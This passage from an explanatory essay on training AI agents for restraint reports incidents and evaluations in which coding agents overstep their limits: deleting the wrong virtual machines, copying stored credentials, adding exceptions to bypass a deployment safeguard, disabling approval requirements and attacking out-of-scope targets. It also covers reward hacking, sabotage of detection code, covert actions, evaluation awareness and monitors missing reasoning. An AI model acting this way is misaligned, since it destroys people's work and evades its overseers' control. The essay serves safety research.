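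A made-up example shows how quickly the balance can shift from habits to search in the model. Suppose the budget is 10,000 bits of optimisation. An ability to search that is worth x bits in every situation uses x² of them, and the rest is split equally among habits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, the best choice is x = 5, which gives each situation 1,002.5 bits, only slightly more than the 1,000 it would get from habits alone. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 50, and the total rises from 100 bits to 125. With 200, it is best to spend the whole budget on search, which doubles the total from 50 bits to 100.

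This matters for restraint because the safety properties of the base optimiser may not transfer to the mesa-optimiser, as with the planner that optimises for "no recorded breakages". Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the trained network's objective match the intended one.

It isn't clear that either DeepMind agent is a planner in this sense. AdA's experiments look like hypothesis testing, but an agent that habitually combined whatever pair it hadn't yet tried would behave in much the same way. Stooke and colleagues say their agent learned heuristics that are useful in many games but not optimal for any of them. Their network compared the estimated value of different options within a goal and switched to a better one, but the researchers had built that comparison into its design. So the largest trials of varied training are compatible with the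 toy model but don't give it much support.

### Practising with extra powers

Designers can't vary everything by hand. *Inner Alignment via Superpowers*, a 2022 forum post, suggests letting the agent create the missing variety. At random times during training, the agent would get actions it normally lacks. In a grid world, it might move a coin, teleport, walk through walls or rewrite any square. The training would also encourage it to explore wherever it was uncertain about the reward.

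Suppose an agent has only ever collected yellow coins. If it could create objects, it could make a yellow line and find that it earns nothing, then make a red coin and find that it earns reward. The agent would learn that coins earn reward whatever their colour. Extra powers could also help an agent distinguish its goal from the means of reaching it. An agent that could sometimes open chests without keys would have no use for keys in those episodes, so reward would not strengthen the habit of collecting them.

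The proposal partly answers the earlier objection that some actions become possible only after training, since the agent would practise some of them in advance. A household robot could learn in simulation that making a vase vanish loses reward, if the reward function penalised it.

One commenter replied that designers have to simulate the powers anyway, so they could train the agent in many environments with the effects already applied at random. The proposers agreed for agents that learn without a model of the world, though they expected an agent to be better at finding its own counterexamples. They saw a bigger advantage for agents that plan with a learned model, because such an agent could alter the world it imagines without changing the real one. The commenter asked how to identify the part of the model that corresponds to moving a coin. The proposers suggested pushing the imagined state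 in random directions and letting the agent learn what each push does. This version also needs a reward function that correctly judges every world the agent can imagine, and side-effect research was meant to avoid the difficulty of writing one.

Another worry was that an agent able to teleport to the coin would always do so and never learn to walk. Giving the agent such powers only at random times should prevent this, because it needs ordinary skills the rest of the time. But the agent might then learn to pursue the right goal only when it has the powers. The proposers hoped that having the same goal with and without the powers would be simpler to learn and therefore more likely. CoinRun gives some reason to doubt this, because the goal that was easier to learn there was the wrong one.

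Another objection was that good behaviour with a few simulated powers doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a vastly more capable system. The proposers were unsure how to apply the method outside simulations. A commenter suggested deliberately weakening a real robot and occasionally restoring its full strength on a test course. This would help find problems before the robot went on sale, but it could cover only powers that the robot's hardware already has. The post describes an experiment with grid worlds but reports no results.

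### Rejecting impossible targets

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a check to the planning of agents that propose a target and then work out how to reach it. In an unfamiliar situation, such an agent may propose a target it can't reach and wrongly judge it feasible. A separate estimator evaluates each proposed target so that the agent can reject infeasible ones.

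The work discusses how skill and aim are related, though it was not designed around that distinction. Judging a target requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it, so a better estimator reduces failures of capability. A better estimator also makes the agent less likely to favour a mistaken target, which reduces goal misgeneralisation.

Checking whether a target is feasible should help when a mistaken target is also impossible. In CoinRun, however, the agent could easily reach the end of the level, so an accurate feasibility check would not have rejected that target. Nor would it reject a parcel robot's planned route through a vase. To reject that route, the estimator would have to predict what the robot would damage, and its training would have to include cases in which the damage mattered.

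## Training coding agents not to destroy other people's work

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, often works in folders that also hold a person's unfinished work. OpenAI now does part of the agent's training in environments where someone else is changing the same files, and rewards the agent for leaving those changes alone.

### How a coding agent learns

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. The model is a neural network that reads a text and writes what comes next, one word or part of a word at a time. When it writes a command, a program runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. The text so far is therefore what the agent observes of its environment, and the policy is how the network chooses the next word or part of a word.

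The model first learns from a huge amount of existing writing and code, then from reinforcement learning. In a typical training episode, a program copies a software project onto an isolated computer, sets a task such as fixing a bug, and lets the model work until it declares that it has finished. The program then runs tests that a correct solution should pass. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's training and safety tests, reinforcement learning teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

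OpenAI doesn't describe its algorithm there, but a common one compares several attempts at the same task:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and Aᵢ is that score minus the average. If Aᵢ is positive, the algorithm makes everything the model wrote in attempt i more likely, and if Aᵢ is negative, less likely. Suppose two of four attempts pass the tests and score 1, and the other two score 0. The average is 0.5, so each successful attempt has an A of +0.5. If one of the successful attempts also deleted a colleague's notes, it still gets +0.5, and the algorithm makes the deletion more likely along with the repair. The program then discards the isolated computer, so the missing notes can't interfere with a later task either.

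### How "clean the folder" can end in lost data

Most programmers keep their projects in Git, a program that stores successive versions of the files. Anyone can return to a version once somebody has committed it, meaning saved it in Git, so a committed file is easy to restore, like the chair in the earlier example. Edits made since the last commit, and files that nobody has added to Git, may exist only in the folder. An agent that deletes them may destroy the only copy, as with the vase.

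OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can hide dangerous operations. (A branch is one line of development within a project.) An agent might carry them out with any of these commands:

| Command | What it does | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| rm -rf | Deletes a folder and all its contents without asking | Every file in it, and Git's stored versions if they are there too |
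| git clean -xfd | Deletes files that Git is not tracking, including those it has orders to ignore | New files, local settings, downloaded data |
| git reset --hard | Returns tracked files to a committed version | All uncommitted edits to those files |
| git push --force | Replaces the history of a shared copy with the agent's own | Colleagues' commits |

Each of the four commands is the right response to some requests. But a user who asks for a clean folder may want only the temporary files deleted, and the agent can't tell from the request whether an unfamiliar file is rubbish or yesterday's experiment. The commands also bypass the wastebasket, where people usually recover things they deleted by mistake.

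A small mistake can make the damage much larger. Suppose a script deletes a temporary folder inside the user's home directory and takes the folder's name from a variable. If the variable is empty, the path points to the home directory itself, and the command deletes everything in it, including the user's documents and settings.

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, which partly protects other people's work by confining the agent's edits to the current project folder and blocking network access, though users can let a command run outside it. The sandbox can't protect a person's edits within the project, because the agent has to be able to change files there.

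### A simulated user who edits the same files

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the model was working. It gave no reason, but one may be that nobody else edits the files in ordinary training. An unexpected change would then usually come from the agent's own mistake or a command it ran, and reverting to the last saved version would be a sensible way to recover. When a user is also editing the files, reverting them destroys the user's work.

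OpenAI therefore added what it calls a "user model" to the training of GPT-5.2-Codex. This simulated user made conflicting edits during the episodes, and the agent was rewarded for not reverting them. OpenAI describes the method only in outline, so the details of the following episode are invented.

1. The training program copies a project onto an isolated computer and asks the agent to make a calendar accept dates in a new format.
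2. The agent reads the code, rewrites a function called read_date and runs the tests. Some of them pass.
3. The simulated user opens the same file, renames the function parse_date and rewrites an error message. Nobody tells the agent.
4. The agent runs the tests again. They fail, because its other code still calls read_date. It asks Git for a list of changes and finds some that it didn't make.
5. The agent now has a choice. It can restore the file's last committed version and redo its own work, which wipes out the user's edits. It can keep the edits and change its other code to call parse_date. It can also stop and ask.
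6. When the agent finishes, the program runs the final tests and checks whether the user's edits are still there. Both results count towards the score.
7. The learning algorithm compares this attempt with others and adjusts the network.

The reward for leaving the edits alone must be large enough to outweigh the advantage of reverting them. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point. An agent that restores the file gets back to code it understands and passes 60% of the time, while one that works around the edits passes 40% of the time. If only the tests count, reverting earns 0.6 points on average and working around the edits earns 0.4, so the agent learns to revert. With a bonus b for leaving the edits alone, working around them earns more if 0.4 + b > 0.6, or b > 0.2.

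But an agent can also collect that bonus by doing nothing. Suppose an attempt at a hard task passes the tests 10% of the time and accidentally overwrites the edits 30% of the time. Trying earns 0.1 + 0.7b on average and stopping immediately earns b, so with a bonus above about 0.33 the agent scores higher by giving up. Designers of impact penalties had the same problem with λ. One solution is to give the bonus only when the tests also pass. Stopping then earns nothing, but b must now be above 0.5 for the agent to gain by sparing the edits on the easier task.

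These episodes meet several of the earlier conditions for rewarding restraint. Reverting other people's edits is often quicker but lowers the score, and the agent may not know in advance that anybody will touch its files. But OpenAI's reward covers only the loss of edits made while the agent is working. The agent has to generalise from that to protecting old files, other machines and everything else people value.

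An agent rewarded only for keeping users' recent edits could also learn to refuse when users want them discarded, so the training would need some episodes in which the simulated user asks for a reversion. OpenAI doesn't mention whether it included any.

### What the scores measure

To check the training, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1.

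| Model | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |

The scores rose with every model, but they are weak evidence that training with the simulated user caused the improvement. OpenAI describes this training only for GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored just 0.01 higher than its predecessor. Most of the benefit may have come earlier if the predecessor had the same training, but if it didn't, better models were already destroying less work without it. Even the best of these models failed about a quarter of a test built to resemble its training.

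For the next model, OpenAI kept the simulated user and also instructed the model, in the command-line version of Codex, to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Such an instruction can work immediately, without any training, but only for people who use that program. It can also make the agent stop to ask more often than users would like.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, with three models called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability. It trained them to work more independently and to avoid overwriting other people's data, even without extra prompting to be cautious. The test deliberately put the user's changes and data in the model's way, so its failure rates are much higher than a user would normally see.

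| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The second measure matters because an agent that never touches a file would score 1 on the first. That agent would score 0 on the second, as would an agent that solved every task by overwriting whatever was in its way. A model can score well on the second measure only by solving tasks and leaving the user's work intact.

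The second measure can still miss a difference that matters to users. If both scores are shares of the same set of attempts, subtraction gives the following breakdown.

| Model | Overwrote something | Overwrote nothing but failed the task | Overwrote nothing and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 41% | 32% |

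GPT-5.5 and Sol finished equally many tasks without damage, but in 5 of every 100 attempts Sol overwrote something where GPT-5.5 only failed the task. A user can retry a failed task but may not be able to recover an overwritten file, so on these figures most users would be better off with GPT-5.5. The comparison may be unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had given its earlier models extra prompting in this test. If GPT-5.5's score includes that help, the test compares Sol's training alone with GPT-5.5's training plus a reminder. In that case, Sol's training achieved most of the reminder's effect.

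Sol's destructive behaviour was at least easier to detect. OpenAI had a second model look for such behaviour by reading only the chain of thought, the reasoning these models write out before acting. The second model succeeded much more often with Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly. OpenAI adds that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol planned more of them.

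### Serious actions outside the test

OpenAI also tested how Sol would behave in ordinary work. It took records of its employees' sessions with coding agents, stopped each at some point, and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. Rerunning old commands could change real systems, so another language model simulated the computer's responses, with access to a copy of the project as it had been at the time. A judge shown one real and one simulated record mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

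A monitoring model then graded each continuation for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 requires a broader plan against the user's interests, and Sol never reached it. But Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company.

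In one of these incidents, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked for them in one place, didn't find them, and chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed the working copies of projects stored there. It acknowledged only afterwards that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

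This resembles the mistake the overwrite test looks for, since the deletion affected somebody's uncommitted work. But nobody edited a file while Sol was working, so there was no conflict for it to notice. The user had asked for a deletion, and Sol deleted the wrong machines. A habit of keeping edits that appear during its work wouldn't apply here, but a habit of destroying only what it has permission to destroy would have saved the machines. Although cases like this could distinguish the two habits, one incident can't establish which one Sol had learned, since any habit sometimes fails.

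In another incident, a job on a remote computer couldn't read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for stored login credentials, copied them to that computer and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised it to move credentials between machines. This overreach destroyed nothing, and an agent could do the same and still score perfectly on the overwrite test.

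OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the agent treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. It suspects that greater persistence partly explains the increase. Sol keeps trying for longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's employees use heavily, and instructions to persist can strengthen the effect.

Persistence could do this in at least two ways. First, a longer run contains more chances to go wrong. If each command has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something, a run of 100 commands does so about 1% of the time, and a run of 1,000 commands about 9.5% of the time, even though the agent is just as careful at every step. Second, an agent tries the obvious routes first, and these are mostly permitted. When they fail, the remaining routes are more likely to involve a substitute machine or somebody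 else's password.

Ordinary training may encourage this. If every training task has a solution and stopping never earns a reward, the agent learns to get around obstacles rather than stop. It would need episodes in which the right response to a missing machine is to report it. Without such episodes, training the agent to finish more tasks and training it to spare other people's work conflict, and the training to spare others' work has to cover every kind of obstacle that the agent is taught to overcome.

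### The September models

An August update to GPT-5.6 brought new versions to ChatGPT, but, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) notes, Codex stayed on those from July. The next large change came with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces, with email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous and similar items lay close together, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran each model with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. These are some of the results, as shares of the relevant attempts:

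| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's unwanted outcomes, so much of Sol's restraint here came from following the policy. Astra behaved almost as well without it, which suggests that more of Astra's restraint came from training. These results may not carry over to the overwrite test, because a model that deletes nothing in a sales program might still revert a programmer's edits.

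OpenAI also repeated its simulation of employees' coding sessions on 54,218 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one per 1,600. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI left out tasks in which the models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and Astra also did better in a separate test of staying within its assigned scope. A smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, received 42 flags on a slightly different set of 50,319 tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol received 66.

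Some of Astra's apparent improvement may be due to the monitor missing more of its bad behaviour. The monitor judged behaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. This is a greater concern for subtler offences, because obvious destruction should still be visible in the commands.

Astra's remaining failures were similar to Sol's. In one, a user asked it to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the project's main branch, so Astra added an exception to the deployment script and tried to deploy with it. In another, Astra set up an assistant to run every hour, gave it far broader permissions than the job needed and turned off the approval requirement. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

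### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has tested its Claude models for similar behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with its predecessors. Mythos Preview failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a test in Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart to Codex, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6.

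Anthropic measured the second, much worse set of rates with prefilled transcripts, in which testers supply the beginning of the model's work and the model continues from there. This can put the model in situations it would rarely get into by itself, such as halfway through a careless action. The rates are therefore best read as a measure of how well a model recovers from a bad start. Mythos Preview was about twice as good at this as Opus 4.6, but still far from reliable.

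In a third comparison, automated evaluations scored each model for reckless use of tools and for deception. Mythos Preview's scores clustered around 1 and 2, while some of Opus 4.6's were as high as 8 or 9. Anthropic's monitoring also found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single responses). This rate can't be compared directly with Sol's one serious flag in 740 tasks, because a task can contain many completions and the two companies monitor for different things.

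*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, judges that Sol was a lot worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at avoiding destructive actions. It also objects to both companies drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from how many times it was flagged on everyday tasks. That objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a new model destroys less than its predecessor on the tasks tested.

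Anthropic relies heavily on written principles in its training. Its published constitution describes how Claude should behave and why, and Anthropic uses it to produce training examples and judge the model's answers. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. OpenAI taught Astra to understand the Model Spec by having it work through many varied examples of how the document's principles apply in real situations. It also gave Astra further practice in several areas, including what common sense means for an agent.

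A principle can cover cases that no training episode contains. "Don't destroy what you have no permission to destroy" applies to a virtual machine as well as to a file, and a language model has been trained on enough text to understand both. Training with the simulated user covers far fewer cases, but it directly trains what the model does when a test is failing. A model might be able to explain the principle and still restore the old file at step 5, because its training on coding tasks had strengthened that habit thousands of times. The two methods could therefore complement each other, since the principle covers more cases and the episodes train the model to act on it.

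### What the companies leave out

The published results don't show how much either method contributes. OpenAI doesn't say what share of training episodes included a simulated user or how large the reward was for preserving its edits. It also doesn't explain how the simulated user chose what to change, or whether it ever complained or asked the agent to revert something. All of these details should affect what an agent learns.

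For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it trained the models to avoid overwriting without the extra prompting, but doesn't describe the episodes it used. For Astra, it made changes throughout training, from the mix of pretraining data to how it graded behaviour in reinforcement learning. It also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in other tasks. Any of these changes, or a more capable model's better ability to predict what its commands would do, could explain the lower rate of destructive actions.

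The same applies to Anthropic's figures, which compare finished models that differ in size, data and many other respects besides their training on written principles. To isolate the effect of the simulated user, a company would have to train two copies of a model identically, except that in one copy's episodes nobody else ever changed the files. It could give both copies the overwrite test and then ask them to delete three machines whose names don't exist. None of the scores above comes from such a comparison.

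## Whether restraint trained into language models reaches new situations

OpenAI's scores don't show how far the effects of training with a simulated user extend beyond the files that the user edits. However, researchers have run controlled experiments on how other habits spread in language models, and much of that work began with bad habits.

### Bad habits that spread

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people. The original model gave no such answers. They called the effect emergent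 misalignment because the training examples contained only code.

When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a lesson on computer security, the model learned to write the same code but its other answers stayed normal, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. Which behavior spreads seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the assistant. In the original set, the assistant misleads somebody who trusts it. The variety of examples also mattered, since models that saw the same 500 examples many times gave fewer bad answers than models that saw 6,000 different ones, even with the same amount of training.

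In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the user's message. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile answers on many subjects, but mainly when the marker was there, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would probably have missed the hostility.

The effect also occurs with training data other than insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

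Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models tended to have it more severely. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that rescoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured effect, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

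### What this implies for good habits

These experiments show that training on a narrow subject can affect behaviour outside that subject. If examples of an assistant betraying its user can change how a model talks about its wishes, examples of an agent sparing its user's files might also change how it treats other people's machines. The security lesson suggests that such examples would have to make the reason for restraint clear, because an agent that keeps an edit because it belongs to somebody shows a different trait from one that keeps it because a program will check.

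The evidence supports restraint less strongly than it may appear to. A trait that shows up in one answer out of five is a serious fault if it is harmful, but nearly useless if it is meant to protect. With such a protective habit, Sol would still have deleted the wrong virtual machines in the earlier incident four times out of five.

Improving one good trait also may not improve others. The Llama experiment included an attempt to repair the fine-tuned model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, meant to make it more honest. On a test of honesty, the model scored 56.3% before fine-tuning, 46.2% after it, and 79.4% or 74.6% with the added pattern, depending on the method. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% or 20.8%. A model that scores well on honesty could similarly be careless with files.

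Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is stronger on some questions than on others. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read each test question before fine-tuning, and found that these recordings could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar ways on the training and test prompts. This suggests that the effects of training spread between prompts the model already represents as similar. If restraint works the same way, what an agent learns from edited files may extend more easily to a colleague's uncommitted work on another machine than to a thermostat setting. However, Zhang and colleagues studied only harmful training, and researchers still dispute why the effect spreads so broadly.

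*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the task in the fine-tuning examples before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. If good habits develop in the same order, an agent could learn to pass a test of keeping users' edits well before it learns to respect other people's work in general. A designer who stopped training when the test scores levelled off would then stop too soon.

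### Safety training that stayed in chat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025) contains the most direct test of whether variety helps good behaviour spread. To produce a model that behaved badly, the researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training program, choosing tasks where such cheats worked.

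The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also became worse in other ways. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, it worked on code for a research project on detecting cheating, and in 12% of runs it tried to make the code less effective. None of this would have raised its score on the coding tasks.

Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding answers that people preferred or that another model judged they would prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, a problem that chat tests alone would not have revealed.

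Safety training on a wider range of prompts was an effective remedy. Because the models started with the same bad behavior, this result is much better evidence that variety helps than a comparison of finished products would be. It also agrees with the CoinRun experiments, where variety helped with the features the designers had varied.

The result has two possible explanations. The wider training may have given the model a general habit of behaving well, which would also restrain it in kinds of work it had never practised. Or it may only have covered more of the kinds of situation in the tests, in which case the designer has to anticipate each kind. One way to find out would be to train the model on email, spreadsheets and coding, but not database administration, and then test it on databases. Repeating this with each kind of work left out in turn would show how much restraint carries over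 from the others.

Two other remedies also worked. Preventing the cheating kept misbehavior from spreading to other situations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread, even though the model still cheated. As in the lesson on computer security, the same actions had a different effect when the model had permission. This matters for coding agents because their ordinary training can reward careless deletions. If a model has learned from its training text that careful people don't delete other people's notes, each rewarded deletion may teach it a bad way to tidy folders and also that it is not a careful agent.

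Anthropic's experiment removed a tendency toward deliberate wrongdoing that the researchers had themselves produced. It is still unknown whether varied training would reduce carelessness as effectively in a model with no harmful goals.

### Training a model not to act covertly

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment with a much wider range of tests. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025).

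The training used written principles. The central one is to take no covert actions, and others require the model to be open about its reasoning and to report conflicts it cannot resolve. The model first learned from examples of reasoning that applied the principles to particular cases. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the principles. OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar with their longer documents on how models should behave.

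The researchers tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments that differed from those in training. Training reduced the rate of covert actions in these tests by a factor of about 30, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. It also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it beforehand. But some serious failures remained, and further adversarial testing found more misbehaviour.

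The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody might be testing their honesty. When the researchers varied this awareness, covert actions became less common as it increased and more common as it decreased.

A rough calculation shows how much it could explain. Let e be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The overall rate of covert action is

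e · (rate when aware) + (1 − e) · (rate when unaware)

If o3 acts covertly in 0.4% of all runs and recognises a fraction e of them as tests, its rate in the other runs can be at most 0.4% / (1 − e). If e is one half, that limit is 0.8%. For the rate in the other runs to still be 13%, o3 would have to recognise about 97% of all runs as tests. Awareness may therefore account for some of the fall, but it is unlikely to account for all of it unless o3 recognised nearly every test. However, e includes runs where o3 recognises the test without writing that down, and nobody can count those by reading its reasoning.

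This is still some of the strongest evidence that a trained principle can generalize to unfamiliar situations. But the principle forbids covert action, and much unwanted damage is done openly, as when an agent deletes the wrong machines and then reports it.

### What Astra did in unfamiliar tests

OpenAI tried to find out how far GPT-6 Astra's training carried over by building several new tests, some of them only after the training was over. OpenAI reports these results at the highest reasoning setting:

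| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round another barrier, such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |

The reviewer is a second model that checks commands Codex wants to run outside its sandbox. When it refuses one, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. The test begins just after a refusal. In most of its failures, Sol tried much the same command again, while Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra didn't try even when the reviewer was deliberately easy to evade and the agent couldn't otherwise complete the task.

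Astra looked for a way around other barriers about one time in five. OpenAI also built this test after the training, and describes most of its situations as low-stakes. An "access denied" error doesn't show whether someone blocked the agent deliberately or forgot to give it access, so the agent has to decide what the barrier means. Astra's restraint therefore seems to have carried over better where the prohibition was clear. The reviewer's messages may also have been familiar to Astra, because the reviewer is part of Codex.

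The third test, which OpenAI used to introduce Astra to the public, is based on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards took some of the benchmark's hardest problems, including ones that may be impossible, and planted a second copy of the prize in nearby infrastructure that was not part of the task. An agent that keeps failing at its assigned problem can try to break into that infrastructure instead. It isn't explicitly told to keep out, so it has to understand that its assignment doesn't extend that far.

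OpenAI has published different rates for how often Sol attacked the planted target: 48% in its launch announcement, 55.4% in the system card, and 56% in *Path to Astra* (2026). These rates are for Sol without the safeguards that normally block such activity. Astra's rate is zero in all three sources. Astra also solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately, so it had not simply refused to take part.

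OpenAI states that it did not build training environments to imitate this test or the incident. If so, the restraint Astra learned from penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks carried over to a new situation, as advocates of varied training would hope. OpenAI points out that a zero in this test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. No failures in 300 runs is also still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%.

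### Another test of scope, with the opposite result

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that block hacking switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through other software that the target relies on.

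Sol did far worse than Astra in OpenAI's test but far better in AISI's. The tests differ in ways that make both results possible.

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Very hard or impossible hacking problems | A hard hacking problem after earlier attempts have failed |
| Temptation | A planted target close to the task | Internet access that seems to be on by accident |
| What counts in the rate | A substantial attack on the planted target | A completed attack on outside software |
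| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% to 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

AISI's rate counts only completed attacks, which favours the less capable model, whereas OpenAI's test also counts failed attempts. Suppose that Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and that Sol completed 18% of its attempts and Astra 83%. These made-up figures would give almost exactly the rates AISI found, with no difference in restraint. Ability can't be the whole explanation, however, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unauthorised activities more often than the older models did, including deceiving the developers of outside software.

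The temptations also differ. The planted target resembles the system at the centre of the Hugging Face incident, where an agent breaks into the systems that run its own test to get the answer. An agent that has learned not to cheat might recognise this as cheating. Attacking outside software is a less direct way to get the answer, and the agent may treat it as part of solving the problem. Astra would get these results if it had learned "don't take the answer from the test's own systems" rather than "attack only what the assignment covers". Other explanations also fit, and only tests that vary one feature at a time could distinguish between them.

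AISI did vary one important feature of its evaluation, which was how the instructions treated the internet. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. (The 12% is lower than the 29.2% in the later account, perhaps because the test or the way of counting changed.) Most of Astra's restraint here came from the wording of the assignment, as one would expect if its training tasks usually spelled out what was off limits.

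Astra was also right to ask for permission, but it sometimes handled the reply badly. It tried to ask the user before taking certain actions in 81% of cases. Help Net Security notes that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A designer who rewards an agent for asking should therefore include episodes in which nobody answers, or in which the answer neither grants nor refuses permission, and reward the agent for holding back.

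### When a model thinks it is in a test

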